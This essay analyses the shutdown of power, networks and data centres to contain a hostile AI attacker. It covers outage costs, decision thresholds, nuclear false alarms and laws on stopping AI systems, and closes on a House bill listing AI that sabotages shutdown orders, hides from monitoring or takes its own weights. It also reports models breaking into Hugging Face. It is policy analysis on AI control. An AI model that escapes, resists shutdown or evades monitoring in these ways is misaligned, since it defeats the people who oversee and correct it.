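On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of the total (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, including every airline on the list. It put their combined loss at $5.4 billion (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Parametrix's chief executive thought the worldwide loss could reach $15 billion, Neowin reports.

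Multiplying that figure by a hundred would not give the cost of losing every computer. Large organizations owned a disproportionate share of the failed machines, which pushes the estimate up. But firms that still had working computers could take over some of the lost business, and no firm could do that after a total shutdown, so the estimate also leaves out some of the losses.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. The researchers could detect them because they were already scanning hospitals' internet services for signs of ransomware. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly supported patient care, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring fetuses. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two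 days. The internet scans could not show whether doctors had found a way around the failures or whether any patients were harmed.

Staff had to repair each crashed machine by hand. Removing an attacker would probably take longer, and ransomware attacks give a better idea of how long. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced onto backup procedures by a cyberattack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million.

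Iran provides the longest test of life without the internet. The government cut access during protests in January 2026 and again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. By May the second shutdown had lasted more than 70 days. Estimates of the damage differ widely:

- An industry official quoted in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* put it at $10 million to $15 million a day, including indirect losses.
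- The monitoring group NetBlocks has a model of lost productivity, online sales and remote work. Fox News reported a figure of about $37 million a day from it.
- An official of the Iran Chamber of Commerce gave $30 million to $40 million in direct losses and up to $80 million in indirect ones, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*.

ASL19 (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate of Iran's output equivalent to about $1 billion a day, so the daily loss was between about 1 and 12 percent of output.

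NetBlocks' total of more than $2.6 billion, reported by ThePrint, equals its daily rate multiplied by 70 days. A constant rate doesn't account for businesses running out of money as the shutdown continues. Iran's government said in January that many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline, SBS reports. An economist told DW that online businesses' revenue had fallen by 50 to 90 percent. Iran also has a domestic network that can keep some banking and government services running when the outside internet is off. A shutdown meant to contain an AI inside the country would have to cut much of that network too.

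### The first day without electricity

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds. *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* (Woodward, 2026) describes failed traffic signals, stranded passengers and shoppers filling trolleys in dim supermarkets. Investigators concluded that many interacting factors caused the collapse. It was the first known blackout caused by excess voltage, according to *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (ECO News, 2026).

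Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout. Four resulted from coping without power, such as by running generators indoors or lighting candles. To find deaths that nobody had linked to the blackout, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, trained a model on deaths from 2010 to 2024 and compared its predictions with actual deaths. In Spain, 167 more people died over three days than the model predicted, an increase of 2.4 percent, with a plausible range of 28 to 300 deaths. An earlier analysis by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths, with a range that includes zero.

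The largest increase was among women aged 85 and over, who more often depend on home nursing, care homes and electrical equipment. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in Portugal, and none in Spain once they counted the whole week. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

Spain's blackout happened in mild weather, but the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States came in August, and a study linked it to a 25 percent rise in deaths from causes other than accidents. The Spanish figure would be far too optimistic as an estimate for a shutdown in a heatwave or a cold winter.

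### The following weeks

The table gives a rough timetable for a rich region that loses all mains electricity and has made no special preparations.

| Time without power | What stops |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Trains, lifts, traffic lights, card payments, most filling stations |
| Hours | Mobile phone masts, medical equipment in homes, water on upper floors, refrigeration |
| Days | Hospital generators that receive no fuel, water treatment, sewage pumping, shop deliveries |
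| Weeks | Supplies of many medicines, wages, most factories |
| Months | Production of fertilizer, pesticides and spare parts, and then part of the harvest |

Many of these failures cause one another. A hospital's generator needs diesel, but filling stations need electricity to pump it from their underground tanks. Tanker drivers need fuel, directions and usually some assurance of pay. A region can therefore run short of diesel even when its tanks are full.

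Water is the most urgent problem after the first day or two. Each person needs roughly 15 liters a day for drinking, cooking and basic washing. Supplying that much to a city of a million would take 500 loads from 30,000-liter tankers every day, not counting water for flushing toilets.

Food runs short quickly in a shutdown, because shops hold only a few days' stock and rely on computers to reorder it. Gruetzemacher thinks that losing digital infrastructure alone for several days could break supply chains. There is no historical case to check this against, because earlier economies depended less on computers.

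### A year without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models what would happen to harvests of four crops if electricity failed worldwide and industry stopped. Those crops supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. The study was a collaboration between German and New Zealand universities and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes.

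In the first year, farmers would have no electric irrigation pumps but could still use leftover supplies. The researchers estimate that spare nitrogen fertilizer would equal about 12 percent of a normal year's use. Diesel stocks would cover about 16 months of farming if nobody else used them, but hospitals and water companies would want diesel for their generators. From the second year, farmers would have no fuel, fertilizer or pesticides, and would plow with cattle.

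| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Losses would be greatest where farming is most industrial, reaching about 75 percent in parts of Central Europe. Africa would lose about a quarter.

The world holds enough food in reserve for four to seven months. If harvests fell by 30 percent, even four months' reserves would in principle fill the gap for just over a year, and people could also eat much of the corn and soybeans that now feed animals. Hunger in the first year would therefore come mostly from failures to distribute food.

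Countries that import food would depend on how exporters behaved. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, applied the later-year losses to a model of trade and found that most countries would lose 25 to 50 percent of their imports. The model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest, but governments might cut exports by more to protect their own supply. A country that normally exports a third of its harvest and loses 30 percent of the harvest would have to cut exports by 90 percent to keep its own people fully supplied. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one export ban could set off others.

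### How far to trust the crop estimates

The researchers fitted their model to differences between places that use a lot of fertilizer, machinery and irrigation today and places that use little. Farmers who have always managed without fertilizer have suitable seed, working animals and a lifetime's practice, so their farms are a poor guide to farms that lose it overnight.

The model's largest omission is probably seed. Most corn farmers plant hybrids bred to do well for one season, and the companies that produce them would probably stop doing so. The model also leaves out farmers' skills and the health of draft animals, and it assumes that people can make tools and distribute supplies. Moersdorf and colleagues think real losses would probably be larger than their estimates. An earlier study based on the literature put the loss at 60 percent.

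The model fits the data well by the usual standard, but it predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, which is clearly wrong. The broad pattern, with industrial farming hit hardest and the second year worse than the first, deserves more confidence than any single percentage.

The disaster in the model is also worse than most deliberate shutdowns would be, because operators who open switches can close them again. A year-long outage would more likely follow an electromagnetic pulse or an attack that destroyed large transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to replace. It could also happen if defenders were afraid to restore power because they had not found the attacker.

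### Making a shutdown survivable

Defenders can reduce the harm most by shortening the time without power. Gruetzemacher suggests that containment might hold if power returned while networks, including people's own devices, stayed disconnected. Pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment would work again, but isolated copies of the attacker could run too. Utilities would have to operate without their networks, so they would need staff at each site to read gauges and to open valves and start pumps by hand. Many utilities have cut such staff because remote control is cheaper.

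A separate circuit for essential services would let operators keep them running while power to everything else was off. The circuit would need little power. If supplying a cubic meter of water takes one kilowatt-hour, a city of a million people using a normal 150 liters each per day needs about 6 megawatts for its water, while the whole city, in a rich country, would draw something like 700 megawatts. But 6 megawatts would also run about 500 copies of the attacker under the earlier energy budget, so an inspector should check that nothing on the circuit has more computing power than its work requires. Diesel generators could supply the circuit for a week, but a year would require a local source such as a small hydroelectric plant, which would also leave the diesel for the harvest.

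The recovery from the Iberian blackout is an encouraging example of restarting a grid from nothing. Some areas had power by 17:00, and by 07:00 the next morning Spain's grid was meeting about 99 percent of demand. But the equipment was mostly undamaged, and connections to France and Morocco helped operators restart the Spanish side. In a worldwide shutdown, a country might get no help from its neighbors. Delay makes restarting harder, because the batteries that operate substation switches last only hours or days. Once they run out, crews would need portable generators and radios at each substation.

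Stockpiling medicine is simpler. Pharmacies could let people who depend on insulin or heart drugs keep an extra month's supply at home, using the oldest first so nothing expires. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to begin because researchers have studied it for years, but he says no state has acted on their work.

Storing several years' food for everyone would be very expensive and could raise prices for people who are already hungry. Moersdorf and colleagues therefore look for ways to produce food without industry. Villages can press protein out of leaves with simple equipment, and seaweed needs little technology to grow. Soybeans take nitrogen from the air, so planting them helps replace fertilizer. Burning wood in a gasifier can produce fuel for engines. Assuming one head of cattle can work five hectares, the researchers estimate that farming the world's roughly 1.6 billion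 hectares of cropland would take about 320 million animals. The world has more than four times that many cattle, but few have pulled a plow.

Foods designed for other catastrophes may not help in a shutdown. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture (2025)* examines how the United States could feed itself if outdoor crops failed but its infrastructure survived. In that case, factories might grow edible microbes on natural gas, but those factories would be useless without electricity. Since an unknown attack could destroy crops or industry, a planner needs some food production that works without crops and some that works without industry.

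### Whether preparation makes leaders too willing to act

If a shutdown would kill thousands of people, a leader may wait for better evidence until the attacker has spread too far to stop. Preparation removes much of this reason to wait, so Gruetzemacher expects it to make leaders more willing to act. He wants the case for acting in an extreme emergency to "unambiguously outweigh the risk of doing nothing".

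Leaders might also order shutdowns when there is no attack, or for reasons of their own. ThePrint reports that Iran's January shutdown helped hide a crackdown that killed thousands of civilians. Iran's domestic network made such shutdowns easier to bear, at least for the government. University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* argues that economic and political damage limits how long a government can keep people offline. The second Iranian shutdown still lasted more than 70 days, so the damage was a weak restraint. A rights advocate quoted in JURIST's *Iran internet blackout enters fifth day* (2026) argues that governments must never impose total internet cuts, even in an emergency.

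If a week without power would kill 1,000 people in an unprepared region and 200 in a prepared one, leaders would have to order more than five times as many unjustified shutdowns before the preparation caused more deaths than it prevented. That is hard to imagine for blackouts, which anger nearly everyone and hurt the government's own supporters. Such an increase is more plausible for internet cuts, which some governments already use against protesters. Counting deaths also leaves out the loss of free speech.

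Who the preparation protects matters more than how much of it there is. Hand-operated water pumps and stocks of medicine protect people in a storm, a real attack or an unnecessary shutdown. Bunkers and private networks that serve only ministers and the army do not reduce the public's losses, and they remove leaders' personal reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown. Governments that want the public to trust them with the power to order a shutdown should therefore prepare homes and hospitals before their own offices.

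### A checklist for planners

The services depend on one another, so losing one can stop the others from working. Hospitals cannot work for long without water, for example, however much diesel they have.

| Service | To bear one week | To bear one year |
|---|---|---|
| Water and sewage | Manual controls, and seven days' fuel at each pumping station | Gravity supply or local power, and a stock of treatment chemicals |
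| Hospitals | Tested generators, paper records, staff who have practiced with both | Local power, spare parts, a plan for which treatments to stop |
| Patients at home | A list of people who need powered equipment, and a place for each | Permanent housing near a powered clinic |
| Medicine | A month's supply with patients or pharmacies | Local production, or a supplier that can still make and deliver |
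| Payments | Cash, or shops willing to record debts on paper | A rationing system that works without computers |
| Fuel | Pumps that work without the mains, and a list of priority users | Diesel set aside for two harvests, then wood gas or animals |
| Food | Two weeks' food at home, and deliveries planned on paper | Reserves until the next good harvest, with seed and hand tools for later ones |
| Communications | Battery radios at every essential site | A repair shop, spare radios and a way to recharge them |
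| Electricity | Power stations that can start alone, and crews who have rehearsed | Spare transformers, and local grids that can run separately |

Tests are a better basis for filling in this table than written plans. A region can test the one-week column by cutting power to one district for an afternoon, with warning and with help ready for vulnerable residents, and recording what fails. It can't rehearse a year without power, but it can plant a few fields without fertilizer or diesel and measure the yield.

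## When to act, and what a false alarm costs

Preparation lowers the number of people a shutdown would kill, so leaders who have prepared can order one on weaker evidence. How strong the evidence must be depends on how many people the shutdown would kill, how many it might save, and how likely it is to work.

### The action threshold

Suppose an action costs C lives whether or not an attack is real. A real attack would kill L people, and the action has a chance e of preventing that. If the probability of a real attack is p, the action saves p × e × L lives on average. This exceeds the cost when

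p > C ÷ (e × L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose a shutdown would kill 1 million people and have a 10 percent chance of stopping an attack that would otherwise kill all 8 billion. The threshold is then 1 million ÷ 800 million, which is 0.125 percent, or 1 in 800. If preparation halved the deaths from the shutdown, the threshold would fall to 1 in 1,600. All these inputs are illustrative assumptions.

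On an ordinary day an attack is much less likely than that. Suppose the chance of one being under way is 1 in 100,000. Evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is during an attack as at other times. For the chance to rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 800, leaders need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 125.

An alarm that sounds falsely on 1 percent of days cannot supply that. Even if it never missed an attack, it would be only 100 times more likely to sound during an attack than on a day without one, so the probability of an attack when it sounded would still be about 0.1 percent. Leaders who shut everything down whenever it sounded would order three or four false shutdowns a year, killing about 3.7 million people a year to save an average of 2.9 million.

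A second alarm with the same error rate changes the result if its errors are independent of the first alarm's. Both would then sound falsely on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and when both sounded, the probability of an attack would be about 9 percent. But if the second alarm also sounded on a tenth of the days when the first was wrong, that probability would be only about 1 percent. This is still above the threshold, but there would be a false shutdown every two or three years, and few governments would stay in power after the second. Requiring both alarms also means missing more attacks. If each independently detects 80 percent of attacks, both will sound for only 64 percent.

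### What waiting is worth

Leaders can often wait for better evidence. Suppose inspectors could settle the question in an hour, and that meanwhile the chance of stopping a real attack would fall from e₀ to e₁. Acting at once saves more lives if the attack is real, and waiting avoids a needless shutdown if it isn't. Acting at once is better when

p × (e₀ − e₁) × L > (1 − p) × C.

The table applies this to the same shutdown, which has a 10 percent chance of working if leaders order it immediately.

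| Chance of stopping the attack after an hour | Act at once if the probability of attack is above |
|---|---|
| 9.9% | 11% |
| 9% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.25% |
| 0% | 0.125% |

Leaders facing a slow attacker should wait even when the probability is many times the basic threshold, but if the attacker could put itself beyond reach within the hour, waiting has no value and the basic threshold applies.

Most checks do not settle the question at once, so leaders also need a rule for when to stop checking. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met a similar problem while working for the US government's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War, and it led the statistician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, as Coleman describes in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. In Wald's test, an observer multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and compares the product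 with two limits fixed in advance. The observer acts if the product passes the upper limit, stands down if it passes the lower one, and otherwise keeps checking.

Suppose that after an alarm, inspectors file a report every hour. During an attack 90 percent of their reports are abnormal, and otherwise 10 percent are. Each abnormal report multiplies the odds of an attack by 9, and each normal one divides them by 9. Against the slow attacker in the table's first row, defenders could shut down once abnormal reports outnumbered normal ones by three, and call off the alarm if normal ones led by two. By the time they shut down, the probability of an attack would have risen from 0.1 percent at the alarm to about 42 percent. During a real attack, reaching that point would usually take three or four hours. About one false alarm in 740 would cause a shutdown, so with three or four false alarms a year,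 a false shutdown would happen about once in 200 years.

If the attacker halved the defenders' chance of success every hour, the defenders would have to decide after the first report. If they acted whenever that report was abnormal, they would order a needless shutdown about once every three years and miss a tenth of the real attacks that set off the alarm. A faster attack therefore hurts defenders even when they react in time, because they have to act on weaker evidence.

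These calculations assume that the reports are independent. Repeated readings from one broken meter violate this assumption, because the meter will give an abnormal reading every hour and the tenth adds almost no evidence to the first.

### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Leaders can also take a less disruptive step while they wait. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three severity classes by how much they disrupt critical infrastructure. The measures below are his, but the costs and chances are assumptions to illustrate how much the thresholds vary. The first row converts lost revenue to lives at roughly $10 million per life.

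| Class | Measures | Cost in lives | Chance of stopping the attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating a suspect system, at most disrupting one data center | 10 | 1% | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 | Closing computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | 100,000 | 5% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of power and production | 1 million | 10% | 1 in 800 |

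The first threshold, 1 percent, is far below the everyday chance of an attack, but it applies only once an alarm has pointed to a particular system, because on an ordinary day nobody knows which system to isolate. Almost any unexplained alarm that points to a system justifies a Class 0 response.

When a middle option exists, the drastic one needs a higher probability of attack to justify it. Moving from Class 1 to Class 2 causes another 900,000 deaths and adds five percentage points to the chance of success, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of attack is above about 1 in 440. After the single alarm in the earlier example, that probability was 0.1 percent, which would justify Class 1 but not Class 2.

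Gruetzemacher sets the thresholds differently, suggesting that Class 1 or Class 2 measures are warranted once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures would. This matches the formula only if the attack is certain and the measure is sure to work. If the attack and the measure's success each had a 50% chance, the damage at stake would have to be four times the damage the measure would cause. His rule also works poorly against an attacker that does little visible harm until it is ready, because the decision should depend on the harm still to come.

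Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic cut-offs for Class 2, because a false positive would do too much damage. He makes an exception for incidents that have already weakened people's ability to order a shutdown, where an automatic trigger with an extreme threshold might help. He also expects the steps between classes to be uneven in practice. If an attack has spread beyond one data center, it has probably spread to many, so a response might jump from one building to a continent.

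### Nuclear false alarms

Nuclear powers have the longest experience of deciding whether to believe an alarm. Around 1980 the United States evaluated missile warnings through telephone conferences among four command posts. The posts included NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that analyzed the sensor data, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on an investigation by two senators, counts the conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980.

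| Conference | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Also senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | Also the president | 0 |

This was a graduated response in which the officers took the least disruptive step several times a day and never reached the last one. One of the four threat assessments followed real Soviet missile launches, which turned out to be for troop training.

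Another followed the false alarm of 9 November 1979, when a simulated attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the displays showed the signature of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missiles. Asking whether the picture made sense would therefore not have exposed the error, but checking it against the sensors did. In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers elsewhere noticed anomalies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none.

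Brown wrote that officials judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In a later summary by the National Security Archive, the conclusion that an attack was under way came eight minutes after NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. Brown was trying to reassure the president, which is a reason to be cautious about his version.

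In June 1980, a failed 46-cent chip caused a false alarm. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

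Hart and Goldwater found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts saw different numbers. Yet according to the reconstruction by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), the alert lasted 33 minutes. A duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but this set off further preparations. Hart and Goldwater report that an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

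The senators thought the system had worked, because people had corrected the machine before anyone took an irrevocable step. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, is less reassured, because officers gave weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see sensor data that contradicted it. Their checklists had no option for a machine that nobody trusted. He accepts that sending crews to their aircraft was arguably reversible, and on 3 June that step was consistent with a low threshold for acting. By 6 June SAC had good reason to distrust the display, so another alarm from it was weak evidence of an attack, but SAC responded the same way.

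NORAD later changed the format of its test message so that any message reporting a number of missiles would trigger an alert at NORAD too. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. An AI warning center could copy both changes cheaply.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then several more. Equipment checks found no fault, but the satellite's visual images did not confirm the launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported the alarm as false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, especially one with only a handful of missiles. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

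Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the danger was somewhat exaggerated in the incident that gave Petrov a reputation for saving the world. Soviet procedure separated the launch order from a preliminary command, which switched on the channels for sending it. Leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving the order, so a false alarm was likely to produce at most the preliminary command.

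The same safeguard applied in January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar operators had probably not received the notice, and the rocket was larger than any previously launched from the site. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig doubts that he did, and no account suggests that Yeltsin issued even the preliminary command. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

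Soviet leaders could set a high threshold for launching because they expected enough of their missiles to survive a first strike, so they lost little by waiting. Retaliation would also have saved few of their own people, so e in the formula was close to zero, which made the threshold very high. A shutdown is meant to prevent the loss, so much weaker evidence justifies it. Defenders also could not safely wait, as the Soviet Union planned to, unless their shutdown equipment could survive the attacker's first move.

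The record may be too comforting, because it covers only a few cases, all of which ended well and few of which came at the height of a crisis. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American false alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Even reversible steps can alarm others. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert, a US official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A government that suddenly closed its data centers could also alarm other governments, so it should agree beforehand on how to explain the step to them.

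### Trust after a false alarm

A false alarm can also make people less likely to believe and follow the next order. Carnation, a town in Washington state, has dam-failure sirens that have repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that if they sounded again, she would wait to find out whether the danger was real.

About 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and studies disagree about how often false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared areas with different shares of false warnings. They found strong evidence that more false alarms in an area's recent past led to more deaths and injuries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf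 Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

The survey relied on self-reported behavior. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which may also reflect other differences between regions. Neither result transfers easily to a shutdown. Sheltering from a tornado takes little time, and a false warning kills almost nobody. If a false shutdown killed thousands, power companies and foreign governments would have much stronger reasons to refuse the next order.

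Even a small loss of trust can outweigh the direct harm. Suppose a false shutdown reduced the chance that a later shutdown would work from 10 to 9 percent, and the chance of a real attack over the following years was 5 percent. The expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.05 × 8 billion, or 4 million lives, four times the deaths from the false shutdown. Including this loss raises the threshold for acting from 0.125 percent to about 0.6 percent.

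Officials can limit the damage from a false alarm by explaining what went wrong. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises that openness from warning agencies can reduce skepticism and strengthen trust in the message and its source. But publishing the evidence behind a false shutdown would help an attacker learn what sets off the alarm, so officials might have to show some of it only to independent reviewers.

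### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI attack. If a shutdown has a 1 to 50 percent chance of working and would kill 100,000 to 10 million people, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 12.5 percent. Officials could pick inputs to reach the answer they wanted. The probability of an attack is even harder to estimate, because there are no past attacks to count.

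Still, any leader who gives or withholds a shutdown order is guessing at these numbers, even if no one writes them down. By this reasoning, refusing a shutdown when the chance of attack is 1 percent makes sense only if the shutdown would save, on average, fewer than 100 people in a real attack for each person it killed. Writing the guesses down before a crisis lets other people challenge them and makes them harder to change during one.

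Rehearsals and studies of past blackouts can also narrow some of the ranges. Rehearsals show how many sites actually shut down when ordered, and the studies give some idea of the death toll. Other decisions don't need precise inputs. Even if the Class 0 threshold in the table were a thousand times too low, a 0.1 percent chance of attack would still exceed the corrected threshold. The uncertainty matters most for Class 2, where it could reverse the decision.

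### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Following the formula literally can have terrible results. Leaders who ordered a shutdown whenever the chance of an attack was exactly 1 in 800 would order about 800 shutdowns for each real attack. The shutdowns would kill 800 million people, and the attack would still succeed nine times in ten. If L also counted people not yet born, and came to 10 million billion, the threshold would fall to one in a billion and any rumor would justify a shutdown. This resembles a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger can extract any sum of money by threatening a large enough harm.

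The formula might justify acting even without an alarm. If the chance of attack were 1 in 100,000 every day, it would justify, every day, any measure with a 10 percent chance of success that killed fewer than 8,000 people a day. Someone who believed those numbers would have good reason to prefer prevention, such as not running the most dangerous systems, because it should lead to far fewer deaths.

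A shutdown also carries a small chance of disaster, since it might start a war or a collapse from which people never recovered. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss as great as the attack would, that would add 800,000 expected deaths to the harm from the shutdown and raise the threshold to 0.225 percent. However large L became, the shutdown would be worthwhile only if it was more likely to prevent such a loss than to cause one. With a 10 percent chance of success, that requires a probability of attack above 0.1 percent. This reply is only as good as the estimate of the chance that a shutdown goes catastrophically wrong, and that estimate is also a guess.

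A government could instead refuse to order a Class 2 shutdown below some fixed probability, whatever the calculation showed. Gruetzemacher's position is close to this. He wants "extremely high-confidence verification" before Class 2 measures, though he admits that leaders may be unable to get it quickly. If the example's numbers were right, waiting for near certainty would be a grave mistake, because at even odds the shutdown would save 400 million lives on average and kill 1 million people. His rule makes more sense as protection against wrong numbers and against leaders who want a pretext.

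A lower minimum, such as 1 percent, would keep much of that protection with a smaller expected loss of life. It would still block some shutdowns that are justified under the formula. At a 0.5 percent chance of attack, for instance, not shutting down would lose 3 million lives on average. But the single alarm that goes wrong three or four times a year could never trigger a Class 2 shutdown by itself, and neither could an argument based only on the stakes.

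## Who may order a shutdown, and how fast it happens

Even with a threshold for when to act, someone needs the authority to order a shutdown. Operators must then verify that the order is genuine and carry it out. Someone must confirm that the machines have stopped, and someone must decide when they may run again. A failure or delay at any of these steps helps the attacker.

Even a stop button that anyone may press can go unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping a machine depends on institutions as well as equipment.

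### What the law covers today

Perez identifies six places where people could halt an AI agent: the model, the connections through which the agent uses other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. Different companies usually control these, and stopping one can leave the others working. If the developer stops the model from answering, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, the program can start again on another server. Halting the agent at any of the six places does not recall a message or payment it has already sent.

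Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies that govern AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation. None of the forty covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

The three laws that apply to a running system are weak in different ways. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority may order anyone to press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, so no particular official is responsible for requesting one. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the duties most clearly. Developers must respond to a serious incident, and state agencies can require them to suspend the system.

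The survey left out laws written mainly for other purposes. Texas rules, for example, let officials disconnect large electricity customers such as data centers, but only when the grid is in trouble. A government facing an AI attack might have to use a law like that beyond its intended purpose.

Perez also had two language models from different developers classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In about 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, fraud and deepfake cases mostly lacked a person with clear legal authority, while cases involving robots, vehicles or agents mostly lacked a technical way to stop the system. The 80 percent figure probably overstates how often people fail to intervene, because a system that someone stops before it does harm may never enter the database.

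### An order under export law

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organizations. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used trade law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

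The government cited a way to bypass the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". After Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass, access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July.

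The episode shows that a government can get a cooperative company to withdraw a product within hours. But the model did not resist, Anthropic knew where it was running, and nobody had to switch off a data center.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, would create a dedicated power to order shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would cover an AI system only if its development took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

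Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the system down

It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. An incident would count if the system

- sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down
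- hid its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission

After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could determine that an incident had occurred and order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would then check. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could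 also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

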